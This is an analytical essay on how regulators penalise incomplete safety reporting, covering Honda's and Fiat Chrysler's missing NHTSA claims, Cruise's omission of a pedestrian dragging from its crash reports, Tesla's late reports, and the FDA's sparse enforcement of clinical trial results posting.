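NHTSA fined Honda $35 million for failing to report death and injury claims and another $35 million for failing to report warranty data. Each fine was the most the law allowed for one series of violations (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2015). The first works out at about $20,000 for each missing claim, but NHTSA did not calculate it per claim.

The law allowed a fine of up to $7,000 a day for each violation. If each of the 1,729 missing claims counted as a violation, the fine would reach the $35 million cap on the third day. If each of the 44 deficient quarterly reports counted as one violation instead, the fine without the cap would still be hundreds of millions of dollars, because the oldest reports were 11 years late. Under either method the cap determined the fine, so Honda would have owed the same $35 million for 500 missing claims ($70,000 each)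 as for 10,000 ($3,500 each).

Honda reported the gap in October 2014 but still paid the maximum fine twice. As in GM's case, a capped fine gives a company little reason to report sooner, and the company pays no fine if the regulator never acts.

The order's other terms may have done more to improve Honda's reporting. Honda had to supply the missing data, write down its procedures, train its staff every year and pay for two outside audits of its reports. It had to publish the audits and could not claim legal privilege over them. The settlement also left prosecutors free to bring criminal charges.

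### Deliberate concealment or neglect

Ditlow (2015), in *CAS Statement on Honda $70 Million Fine*, called for a criminal investigation on behalf of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, and argued that $70 million was too small a fine when the unreported defects included Takata's airbags. Honda's conduct after 2011 gives some support to the case for such an investigation. The company knew of the problem and corrected it for new claims, but it left NHTSA's question unanswered and did not file the old claims. Its interpretation of "notice" also excluded more claims than it had reported.

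Klein argued that Honda had not tried to hide any particular defect. The same blank boxes appeared in files on pressure washers and outboard motors, which the TREAD Act does not cover. The missing car claims were spread across models roughly in line with sales, and most of the injuries seemed minor. The claims also involved many different faults. Of 396 claims Klein analysed, 166 concerned airbags that had not inflated, 25 unintended acceleration, 24 brakes and 24 seat belts.

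Klein's firm regularly worked for Honda. He found no records from 2003 showing how the company had set up its system. His analysis of models and faults left out the 1,298 claims that Honda had excluded through its narrow interpretation, which were three-quarters of the missing claims, so it does not rule out a pattern among them. It also can't show whether anyone at Honda was content to let the total look low.

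The Takata cases are better evidence against concealment. In *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*, Nawaguna (2015) reported that eight of the missing claims involved ruptured Takata airbags. Klein found that Honda had told NHTSA about all eight separately, as part of the airbag investigation. In September 2009, for example, Honda gave NHTSA details of the crash that killed Ashley Parham in Oklahoma, including the ruptured inflator, but a blank date box kept her death out of that quarter's report.

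Still, the omission kept information from the public, because anyone can see the death and injury claims in the early warning database. According to *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine*, an analysis by the consulting firm Safety Research & Strategies, NHTSA had also allowed Honda to file its recall notices without mentioning any deaths or injuries from the airbags.

Before 2011, Honda probably failed to report death and injury claims out of neglect. After that, some people at Honda knew the reports were incomplete but did not pursue the matter, which the company later described as a lack of urgency. Sending NHTSA a few hundred more claims a year costs a carmaker almost nothing, so Honda had little to gain directly from omitting them. It could have benefited indirectly, because NHTSA was less likely to notice a defect and press for a recall if it received fewer claims.

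A larger fine has less effect on neglect than on deliberate concealment. If Honda had hidden the claims on purpose, the obvious remedy would be a larger expected penalty, especially a fine that rises with every claim left out. But the assistants who left the boxes blank did not know that the boxes mattered, so they had no penalty in mind. A fine could have helped only by persuading senior managers to pay someone to check the reports, and Honda had nobody in charge of the whole process. Managers are unlikely to pay for such checks unless they expect the regulator to check some reports too.

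NHTSA made few requests for the documents behind manufacturers' quarterly figures. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that these requests fell from 23 a year in 2006–2009 to 4 a year in 2010–2014. NHTSA staff knew that one carmaker, which the auditors do not name but whose case matches Honda's, reported less than comparable companies. Staff also discovered in 2004 that a maker of recreational vehicles was not filing required death and injury data, but took no action for almost ten years.

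In the simple model of concealment, a company pays once someone discovers what it left out. NHTSA's staff discovered the gap in Honda's reports by comparing two lists, but Honda paid nothing for nearly three years afterwards. The chance of a penalty is therefore the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance that the regulator then acts. If those chances were 50% and 20%, a $35 million fine would have an expected cost of $3.5 million.

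### Fiat Chrysler and the reports since 2015

When NHTSA announced Honda's fine in January 2015, the agency's head said the fine sent a very clear message to the whole industry. Fiat Chrysler's reports had also been incomplete since 2003, but the company did not come forward. AutoInformed's *US DOT Fines Fiat Chrysler $70 Million more* reported that NHTSA pointed out discrepancies to the company in late July, and that in September the company confirmed significantly under-reporting deaths and injuries. NHTSA had just penalised Fiat Chrysler $105 million for mishandling 23 recalls.

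Fiat Chrysler's explanation resembled Honda's. Its software did not recognise when reportable information had arrived or changed, and nobody had added the company's new brands to the system. According to Fox Business' *Fiat Chrysler Slapped with $70 Million Fine*, NHTSA attributed the failures to these faults and did not accuse the company of intentionally withholding information. NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015) set the penalty at $70 million before an outside audit had finished establishing how much was missing, so the number of claims cannot have determined this fine either.

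Fiat Chrysler was the fifth manufacturer in 14 months to settle with NHTSA over missing early warning reports, according to NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlements*. The others were Honda, Ferrari, the recreational vehicle maker Forest River and the motorcycle maker Triumph. So many settlements in so short a time suggest that incomplete reports were common and that NHTSA had only recently begun to look for them. Some companies may have corrected their reports quietly after Honda's fine, and they would not appear among the settlements.

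Checks have improved since then. In a letter to the Senate, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) confirmed that NHTSA's analysts now had to compare the reports with other safety data every quarter, the kind of comparison that had exposed the gap in Honda's reports. The second outside audit of Honda, which the company sent to NHTSA in February 2016, made only one observation that called for improvement. But in 2023 the truck maker Volvo Group agreed to a $130 million penalty for violations that included unreported deaths and injuries. According to FreightWaves' *NHTSA fines Volvo Group $130M for slow reporting of recalls*, NHTSA had opened that inquiry in October 2018, more than four years before the penalty.

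NHTSA may not learn much from the reports, even when they are complete. According to an NHTSA document cited by Safety Research & Strategies, the reports had contributed to 225 investigations by October 2011, including 68 that began from this data alone. But NHTSA's chief counsel told a legal conference that the data were "not early" and sometimes not much of a warning. The heads of its investigative teams told the auditors that the quarterly counts were of little use because manufacturers sorted similar faults under different codes.

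The codes are also too broad to reveal many defects. Airbags that burst, fail to inflate or go off without a crash all get the same code. If Honda had reported every claim, its eight ruptures would have appeared among at least 200 other missing airbag claims, and NHTSA already had the details of all eight. By 2016 the agency had concluded that the data could not support a statistical test to distinguish signs of a defect from chance, and had asked outside experts to review its methods. Carmakers still have to file the reports, and NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* page lists a deadline for every quarter of 2026.

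## Cruise's false report of a robotaxi crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by GM, left the worst part of a crash out of two written reports to NHTSA in October 2023. About an hour before filing the first report, it had sent the agency a video showing the part it left out. Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, which mattered far less than losing its permit to run driverless cars in California.

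### Crash reports within days

The early warning reports that Honda got wrong are of little use for automated cars, because they arrive too late for NHTSA to investigate a crash promptly and don't identify cars with automated systems. In June 2021 NHTSA therefore ordered companies to report individual crashes, and it has since amended the order three times.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers systems that do all the driving, at least in some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit. For systems that do all the driving, the company must also report crashes after which a vehicle was towed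 away, and report many minor collisions monthly.

The deadline runs from when a company receives notice of the crash. NHTSA defined "notice" to include information in any form and from any source, even a phone call or a news story the company has not verified. Honda could not have read the word so narrowly under this order.

In 2023 companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report within ten days. Since June 2025 they have had five days to report, and they must send an update only if important details change. NHTSA explained the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which it prepared in 2026 to renew its authority to collect the reports. It said that it often took several days to follow up on a report anyway, and that most companies contact it directly as soon as they learn of a notable crash. The second reason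 is weak, because Cruise's staff contacted NHTSA the next morning but didn't mention the most important fact.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, subject to the same cap as other reporting failures. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it.

### What Cruise knew by the next morning

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath, and its system classed the impact as a minor collision. It was designed to pull over after a minor collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her with it.

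The car could have continued for 100 feet. According to the technology writer Luu's notes on the case, it stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the difference in wheel speeds triggered a sensor fault. The woman survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told its regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, draws on interviews with 88 staff and contractors and on more than 205,000 documents. At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise director posted a message, in a channel with 77 employees, that the car had moved another one or two car lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the woman had been under it at the time, and the director replied that he believed so. More than 100 people joined a 6 a.m. meeting where attendees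 discussed the dragging. During the meeting, the chief operating officer told six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, that the car had moved.

By then Cruise's managers were preoccupied with the news coverage, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". The first stories blamed the Cruise car for the crash and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had good reason to correct these stories, but its press office was telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Senior staff learned that morning that this was wrong and decided not to change the company's public statement. One employee summarised the leaders' position as not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". The press office kept giving reporters the false account into the afternoon.

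### What the regulators saw

Cruise planned to play government officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then wait for questions. In three of the first day's meetings, the video froze or went dark because the director showing it had a poor internet connection at home. Nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed.

| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the full video |
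|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed at the crucial point, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | The same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | The video ran with connection problems, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | Cruise telephoned, and its staff say the commission declined to see the video | 19 October |
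| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The video worked, and officials noticed the dragging and asked about it | 3 October |

Before the NHTSA briefing, a senior Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. Nobody asked, and after the meeting Cruise's staff marked the prepared question "not discussed". Another lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it had the full video. Cruise uploaded the full video at 1:40 p.m.

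At 2:37 p.m. Cruise filed its one-day report. The order asked for a written description of events before, during and after the crash, but the report ended with the car hitting the woman. The paralegal who drafted it said he didn't know about the dragging. He sent it for approval to the communications director and the same two lawyers, who did know. They or others changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody raised the dragging. Some staff later argued that the order required only an account of the collision. Quinn Emanuel rejected this reading, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details".

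The ten-day report also left out the dragging. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the crash or the woman's condition. One replied that he had heard nothing, but he was referring only to her condition. The paralegal filed the old account and added that there were no updates. No lawyer checked the report, although *Forbes* had published a local politician's account of the dragging four days earlier. Like the assistants at Honda who left date boxes blank, the paralegal did work that affected the accuracy of a federal report, but nobody had given him the information he needed.

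NHTSA learned of the dragging by watching the video, and on 13 October one of its officials told Cruise that the briefing had left it out. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV asked for a fuller video on 10 October, and Cruise at first offered to show it on a shared screen. Cruise finally described the dragging in writing in its 30-day report to NHTSA on 2 November, after GM had urged Cruise's chief legal officer to take a closer look.

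### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive its regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to government. According to the summary of the review in Liedtke's *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation* (2024), Cruise at first believed that California regulators had seen the whole video and learned only later that they had not. Some of those giving the briefings also knew too little to tell regulators what they had missed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that colleagues who knew of the dragging hadn't told these presenters, so the presenters found out while watching the video with officials.

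That belief cannot excuse everyone. One of the lawyers wrote on the day of the meeting that the video had cut out. In late October he drafted an explanation for staff saying that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video before filing its report. The company never used the draft, but it suggests how easily people could come to describe the disclosure Cruise had planned instead of the one it made.

Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's review, Cruise admitted to a crime that requires intent. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, the company accepted a charge of giving NHTSA a false record in order to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors had seen some privileged documents and interviewed witnesses. Quinn Emanuel worked for the companies it was investigating and did not interview any regulators.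 Still, a company may admit to a charge because settling is safer than going to trial.

Cruise probably expected regulators to learn of the dragging but didn't want to bring it up itself. A company trying to hide it would hardly have sent NHTSA the video. But after the video failed, several people knew that NHTSA had missed the most important part, and they still let the written report omit it. Luu considers Cruise's behaviour normal for a technology company, and probably more open than most. If so, Cruise's mistake was to treat a safety regulator as it might have treated a journalist, answering questions without volunteering anything.

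The simple model of concealment does not explain Cruise's conduct well. NHTSA already had the video, so the chance of detection was close to 100%, and even a small fine should have made an honest report the cheaper choice. The people involved were thinking about press coverage. Cruise feared that the crash itself would lose it business, which gave it a reason to say less, whatever the penalty for doing so.

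### Fines of $2.1 million and a lost permit

Cruise paid three fines for what it had failed to disclose:

| Authority | Fine | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1,500,000 | A plan to improve its reporting, and extra reporting for at least two years |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | A three-year deferred prosecution agreement, with a safety compliance programme and annual reports |
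| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | |
| Total | $2,112,500 | |

The commission could have fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to Liedtke, and Cruise had offered $75,000. TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) gives the final figure. The Justice Department credited Cruise with publishing the findings of its internal investigation, sharing evidence and parting with the employees responsible. Cruise cooperated only after learning that prosecutors had opened a case, so this was not self-reporting.

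NHTSA fined Cruise less than 2% of the $105 million maximum set by Congress, so the statutory cap did not determine the fine as it had for GM and Honda. When there is only one crash, the daily rate limits the fine more tightly. At today's rate, two false reports left uncorrected for about 30 and 23 days would bring a fine of just under $1.5 million. The match with the actual fine may be a coincidence, but the calculation suggests that NHTSA can impose only a small fine for concealing a single crash, however serious. Unlike a carmaker that only reports late, Cruise also faced a criminal charge, because it had put a false account in writing.

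The DMV acted much faster, suspending Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. Claims Journal reported that the chief executive and another co-founder resigned, and that Cruise fired nine executives, including its chief operating officer and chief legal officer, and cut a quarter of its workforce. A year later Cruise was still testing cars with human supervisors. Meanwhile its competitor Waymo was giving more than 150,000 rides a week, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

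GM had forecast that Cruise would bring in $1 billion in 2025, and the three fines together were less than one day of that revenue. The forecast may well have been too optimistic, since Cruise had been losing billions of dollars, but the permit was clearly worth far more to Cruise than the fines cost.

### How much the concealment cost

Cruise would have had some of these losses even if it had reported everything about the crash. GM's settlement with the injured woman, worth at least $8 million, compensated her for her injuries. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the driving systems in 950 cars because of how the car in the crash had moved after the impact. NHTSA's investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians also covered three other incidents, two of which the agency knew about only from social media.

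The three fines, by contrast, punished the omissions. It is less clear whether the suspension punished the omissions or the car's behaviour. The DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the car's second movement, and Quinn Emanuel called the order a "self-inflicted wound". But the DMV also objected that the movement had increased the risk of further injury, which would have been a concern even if Cruise had disclosed it. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers had asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it.

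The DMV also restricts permits over hazards on the road. In November 2026 it ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026), and within days it issued two recalls. But the order applied only to freeways, while Cruise lost permission to run driverless cars anywhere in the state. Cruise's silence may explain some of that difference, and so may the woman's injuries.

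The concealment had even less to do with GM's withdrawal. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, problems Cruise would have faced even if it had reported every incident honestly. The suspension probably made both worse, because Cruise lost a year while Waymo expanded. Cruise had no listed shares, so researchers cannot use its share price to separate the effect of the crash from that of the cover-up. A reasonable guess is that without the concealment, Cruise would have faced a recall and perhaps a short suspension rather than a long one, and most of the executives who left would have kept their jobs. The concealment probably hastened the end of the robotaxi business, but there is little evidence that it was the main cause.

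A regulator can suspend a permit immediately, and a larger business loses more when it does. Suspension also hurts managers, who lose the service they were hired to run. GM and Honda faced no comparable threat, because an ordinary carmaker doesn't need a state's permission for its customers to keep driving. But the threat of suspension can also make companies afraid to report honestly. Suppose an honest account of the dragging would have carried a 30% chance of suspension, and the DMV always suspended companies it caught hiding such a thing. Cruise would then have done better to stay silent if the chance of discovery was below 30%, no matter how much the permit was worth.

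### Tesla's late reports

Tesla has reported crashes late on a larger scale. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened. Most of the reports were due within one or five days. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and others over time. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

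In October 2025, NHTSA listed 123 of Tesla's crash reports and demanded an explanation for each. The agency wrote in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that some of Tesla's data sources had not been feeding into its crash reports, and that the company had gone through the backlog after noticing this. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, citing a newspaper article about it.

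The dispute may depend on when Tesla received notice. NHTSA asked for the date the first Tesla employee learned of each crash, but the cars sent much of the information automatically. If the deadline runs from the day an employee reads the data, a company can gain time by reading it late, much as GM gained time by putting off a committee's vote. NHTSA's broad definition of notice seems designed to prevent this.

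Tesla could face a much larger fine than Cruise did. If each of the 123 reports counted as a violation, the total would reach the $139.4 million cap after 41 days. But prompt reporting has risks too, because it can lead to an investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that crash reports under the same order led the agency in October 2024 to investigate about 2.4 million Teslas over collisions in poor visibility.

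Even complete reports may tell the public little. In a June 2026 letter, two senators complained that Tesla was the only company that regularly withheld crash details as confidential business information (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also noted that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so its automatic system may miss some of the worst cases. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so outsiders can't tell whether a low number of crashes reflects safe cars, few miles or missing reports.

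Tesla answered NHTSA's questions on 21 November 2025 and asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its answers secret permanently. By early December 2026, more than 15 months after opening the inquiry, NHTSA had apparently published no finding or penalty.

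## Clinical trial results that the law requires and sponsors do not post

For years NHTSA could not easily tell that Honda's reports were incomplete, because nothing in them showed what the company had left out. Missing clinical trial results are much easier to detect. The sponsor of a trial, meaning the company, university or hospital responsible for it, must list it on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public American register, soon after it begins and add the results later. If the sponsor posts no results, that part of the entry stays blank, and anyone can see it. Thousands of entries are missing results. The FDA can fine the sponsors, but by November 2026 it had apparently never done so.

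### How missing results mislead doctors

Doctors usually judge a treatment by reviews and guidelines that combine all the trials their writers can find. The combined result is wrong if the missing trials had different results from the rest. Suppose researchers test a drug in eight trials of equal size. In four of them, the drug helps 10 more patients in every 100 than a placebo does, and in the other four it does no better than the placebo. The average benefit is 5 patients in every 100. If the sponsors release only the four successful trials, doctors will think the benefit is 10 in every 100, even though every trial they can read is accurate.

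The FDA believes that companies often fail to disclose negative results, so the public record exaggerates how often new drugs succeed and can misrepresent their safety. Goldacre (2015) wrote in *How to Get All Trials Reported* that doctors, researchers and patients routinely lack the methods and results of trials. Researchers who do not know that a treatment has failed may also test it again on new volunteers.

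The FDA often knows more about a drug than doctors do, because a company that applies to sell one gives the agency far more data than a register entry contains. The agency also publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. In a letter to campaigners, the FDA (2024) pointed out that people generally cannot judge a product's safety from its register entry alone. The register therefore matters most for products that never reached the market and for trials run after approval, which came too late for the original review.

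### What the 2007 Act requires

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 created the duty to post results. The duty applies to trials in which researchers give patients a drug, biological product or medical device that the FDA regulates, not to studies that only observe patients. The trial must also have a link to the United States. One American site or an American-made product exported for the trial is enough, according to the law firm King & Spalding's guide for sponsors, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). The law exempts phase 1 drug trials, the first small tests in people, and small feasibility studies of devices.

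A sponsor must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Nobody knows by then how the trial will turn out, so a sponsor cannot register only its successes, and the regulator has a record of the trial before there are any results to hide.

The results are due one year after the primary completion date, the day on which researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. This holds even if the sponsor stopped the trial early. The law does allow some delays:

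- A sponsor can wait up to two more years if the product is still in development, or if the sponsor wants approval for a new use. The wait ends sooner if the FDA approves the product, because the results are then due within 30 days.
- A sponsor can ask for an extension for good cause, such as a natural disaster at a trial site, or a risk that early publication would bias data still being collected.
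- In extraordinary circumstances, a sponsor can ask for a waiver.

The sponsor has to apply for any of these before the original deadline, so they do not excuse one who simply forgot.

The duty had little force for its first decade. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017, and the first results under them were due a year later. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that a federal court extended the duty in February 2020 to trials from the previous ten years. Sponsors of those older trials are still exempt if the FDA has never approved the product.

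### A daily fine that starts with a letter

The statute, which appears in govinfo's *Injunction proceedings*, sets two penalties. One is a maximum of $10,000 for all the violations that the FDA pursues in a single proceeding. The other is up to $10,000 a day, starting only if the sponsor has not corrected the violation 30 days after a formal notice from the FDA. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the fine as up to $10,000 a day until the sponsor corrects the violation, which leaves out the first penalty and the 30-day period. With inflation, each maximum is now $15,107, according to eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*. The statute does not cap the total of the daily fines, whereas a carmaker's fines are capped at $139.4 million.

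Before sending a formal notice, the FDA normally sends a pre-notice, a letter that asks the sponsor to check its records and post anything overdue. After 30 days, it reviews the trial again. If it determines that the sponsor has broken the law, it must issue and publish a Notice of Noncompliance. The sponsor then has another 30 days before a daily fine can begin. In its 2020 guidance, the agency wrote that it "generally intends to seek civil money penalties" if a sponsor ignores this notice, as the professional society RAPS reported. The FDA can also ask a court for an injunction or seek criminal charges. Since March 2026, some sponsors have received an email reminder before the pre-notice, but it has no legal effect.

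On paper, an overdue trial could cost its sponsor anything from a trivial sum to several million dollars:

| When the sponsor posts the results | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Five years late, before any formal notice | $15,107 |
| Within 30 days of a formal notice | $15,107 |
| 180 days after that 30-day period | $2.7 million |
| One year after that 30-day period | $5.5 million |

These maximums do not depend on the length of the original delay. A company that gains more than $15,107 by withholding the results of a failed trial can wait for the notice, post the results within 30 days and still profit. It also gains time whenever the FDA is slow to decide.

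### How many results are missing

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (2020), by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, was the first full assessment of compliance with the 2017 rules. It covered 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had met the one-year deadline for only 41% of them. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days longer than the law allows, but sponsors had submitted nothing for more than a third of the trials. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and the researchers thought lack of enforcement was the likely reason.

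In 2026 the FDA searched the register for trials that were very likely covered by the law and past their deadline, and found that 29.6% had no results. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*, an article by the campaign group TranspariMED, cites a lower figure of 21.5% from an independent tracker. The register does not definitively identify which trials the law covers, so any count is an estimate. The FDA also did not disclose what period it examined, and a count that included more older trials could easily give a different figure.

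Two studies of universities looked at wider groups of trials, many or most of which the law may not cover. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. The study of British universities examined trials that thirty universities had listed on the American register by October 2020.

| Trials counted | Posted on time | Posted at any time |
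|---|---|---|
| 4,209 trials due under the law, DeVito and colleagues | 41% | 64% |
| Trials very likely to be covered, FDA, 2026 | Not given | 70% |
| Trials due under the law, independent tracker, 2026 | Not given | 79% |
| Trials at seven California universities, covered or not | Not given | 46% |
| Trials at thirty British universities, almost none covered | Not given | About 10% |

The share of covered trials with results seems to have risen since 2020, but this may be because sponsors of older trials have had more time to post late results. A trial counts as reported even if its results were posted three years late. Counting only the results posted on time would show whether sponsors have become more punctual.

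The British figures suggest that a legal duty has some effect even when nobody enforces it. Only four of the British universities' 1,468 unreported trials fell under the American law. About nine in ten trials had no entry where no law required one, compared with about a third of the trials that DeVito and colleagues examined, which the law covered. British researchers also had less reason to use an American website, so the law probably explains only part of this gap.

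Results missing from the register are sometimes published elsewhere. In the California study, researchers had published journal articles on 69% of the trials but posted results on the register for only 46%. Many academics evidently consider a trial reported once a journal has published it. Within five years of completion, 81% of the trials had results available in some form. The other 19% are more worrying, because doctors could not find their results anywhere.

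### Eight notices in five years

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The agency had sent more than 40 of those pre-notices when it issued its first formal notice in April 2021, the National Law Review reported at the time, so it averaged fewer than 40 a year after that. In March 2026 it found more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack properly submitted results. At 40 letters a year and one trial per letter, it would need about 75 years to send letters about all of them.

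The eight formal notices went to companies, a foundation and two individual doctors, and none went to the largest drugmakers. In July 2026, the column for fines on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties was empty for all eight. Six entries show a response letter dated three and a half to ten months after the notice. If any of those sponsors took that long to post its results, the FDA could have fined it more than $1 million, but the sponsors may well have posted their results months before the letter.

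On these numbers, the expected penalty is very small. Eight notices for some 3,000 overdue trials is about one in 400. If the FDA had fined each of those eight sponsors $15,107 and they had then posted their results within 30 days, the expected fine for an overdue trial would be about $40. This estimate is rough because the 3,000 trials exclude those whose sponsors have already posted their results late, but no plausible correction would make the fine large enough to influence a drug company.

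By December 2023 the FDA had resolved all five of the notices it had issued, so it may have had nobody left to fine. The lack of fines therefore does not show that it backs down when a sponsor defies it. Pre-notices also seem to work well. RAPS reported that Ramachandran and colleagues examined 57 of them and found that the median sponsor submitted the missing information within 22 days. The weak point is that the FDA sends few letters. Most sponsors with overdue results have never received one, so they have had no reason to consider the consequences of ignoring it.

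### Why the FDA prefers reminders

In February 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, follow them up more strictly, and fine sponsors that still did not comply. A year later the agency refused all three requests and agreed only to publish its pre-notices, which it had started doing in December 2023.

The FDA's first reason was the work each letter takes. Most studies on the register fall outside the law, and no software can reliably pick out those the law covers, so staff have to check unpublished documents, such as a company's application to test a drug, before they can write to the sponsor. The agency said it would rather use its limited staff where they do the most for public health, such as on reviewing inspections of clinical trials.

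Fining sponsors would take even more work. The FDA has to assemble evidence and choose witnesses before it files a case, then prove the violation at a hearing before an administrative law judge. The sponsor can appeal to a board in the health department and then to a federal court. If the sponsor posts promptly after a notice, the FDA can collect at most $15,107, so the case would probably cost the government more than it brought in.

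That reasoning leaves out the effect of a fine on other sponsors. One well-publicised penalty of several million dollars might persuade hundreds of them to check their records. UAEM's request for 250 letters a year was also modest, given that letters usually bring in the results within weeks. The FDA's better argument was that letters already achieve the purpose of fines, but that supports sending more letters.

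The agency also said that it had inspected sponsors more than 430 times since 2017 and had found few violations of the posting rules. This is hard to reconcile with its later finding that nearly 30% of trials lacked results. The sponsors it inspects may be better organised than most, or may tidy up their records before the inspectors arrive. Either way, inspections are a poor way to find missing results, since fewer than 5% of the pre-notices came from inspections and complaints. Most of the rest came from searches of the FDA's data.

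### The messages of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers connected with the 3,000 or so trials, asking them to submit their results voluntarily. The agency told the magazine *Undark* that this was its first broad email campaign, and that automated messages made better use of its resources than reviewing each case. Because the messages did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, staff did not have to establish first that the law applied. TranspariMED had suggested this approach to the agency and expects it to bring in hundreds of missing results.

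The email may not work as well as the pre-notices did. In each pre-notice, the FDA named one trial that it had already looked into, quoted the penalties and asked for a written answer within 30 days. A sponsor can more easily ignore an email that went to 2,200 others. Christopher Morten, a lawyer who worked on UAEM's petition, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED planned to request the list of recipients and check how many posted their results, which would be a much larger test of reminders than the 57 letters.

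The FDA has also continued to send formal letters. In a pre-notice signed on 17 March 2026, it told the drug company Duchesnay that it seemed to owe results for a trial of Diclegis, a medicine for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results into the register's submission system as recently as June 2022 but never completed the submission. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency wrote to Duchesnay again in October, and also to the biotech company Addex. If the second letter to Duchesnay was a formal notice, as the timing suggests, the daily fine could have begun in November. TranspariMED still counted no fines when it updated its article that month.

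Marty Makary, who announced the March campaign as FDA commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", but he no longer runs the agency. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. A temporary leader may be less inclined to bring the FDA's first case for fines under this law.

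### Companies report more often than universities

DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and the US government, a group that includes universities. If 30% of university trials complied, about 57% of company trials would. If sponsors left out results mainly to protect their profits, we would expect companies to have the worst record instead. The sponsor's size made an even larger difference, with almost 12 times the odds for sponsors that ran many trials as for smaller ones. That would raise a compliance rate of 30% to about 84%.

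A large sponsor can employ staff to meet these deadlines, while a university may leave the task to a researcher who has moved on to another project. Wicks and Clissold, who advise sponsors, blame most failures on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible. Sometimes the sponsor has gone out of business. Two other lawyers told Al-Faruque that researchers often do not know about the duty, or think mainly about publishing in a journal. Lawyers for sponsors have an interest in this explanation, but the figures on sponsor size support it. TranspariMED, which has no such interest, also says that deliberate concealment is less of a problem within universities, where reporting a treatment that did not work does little for a researcher's career.

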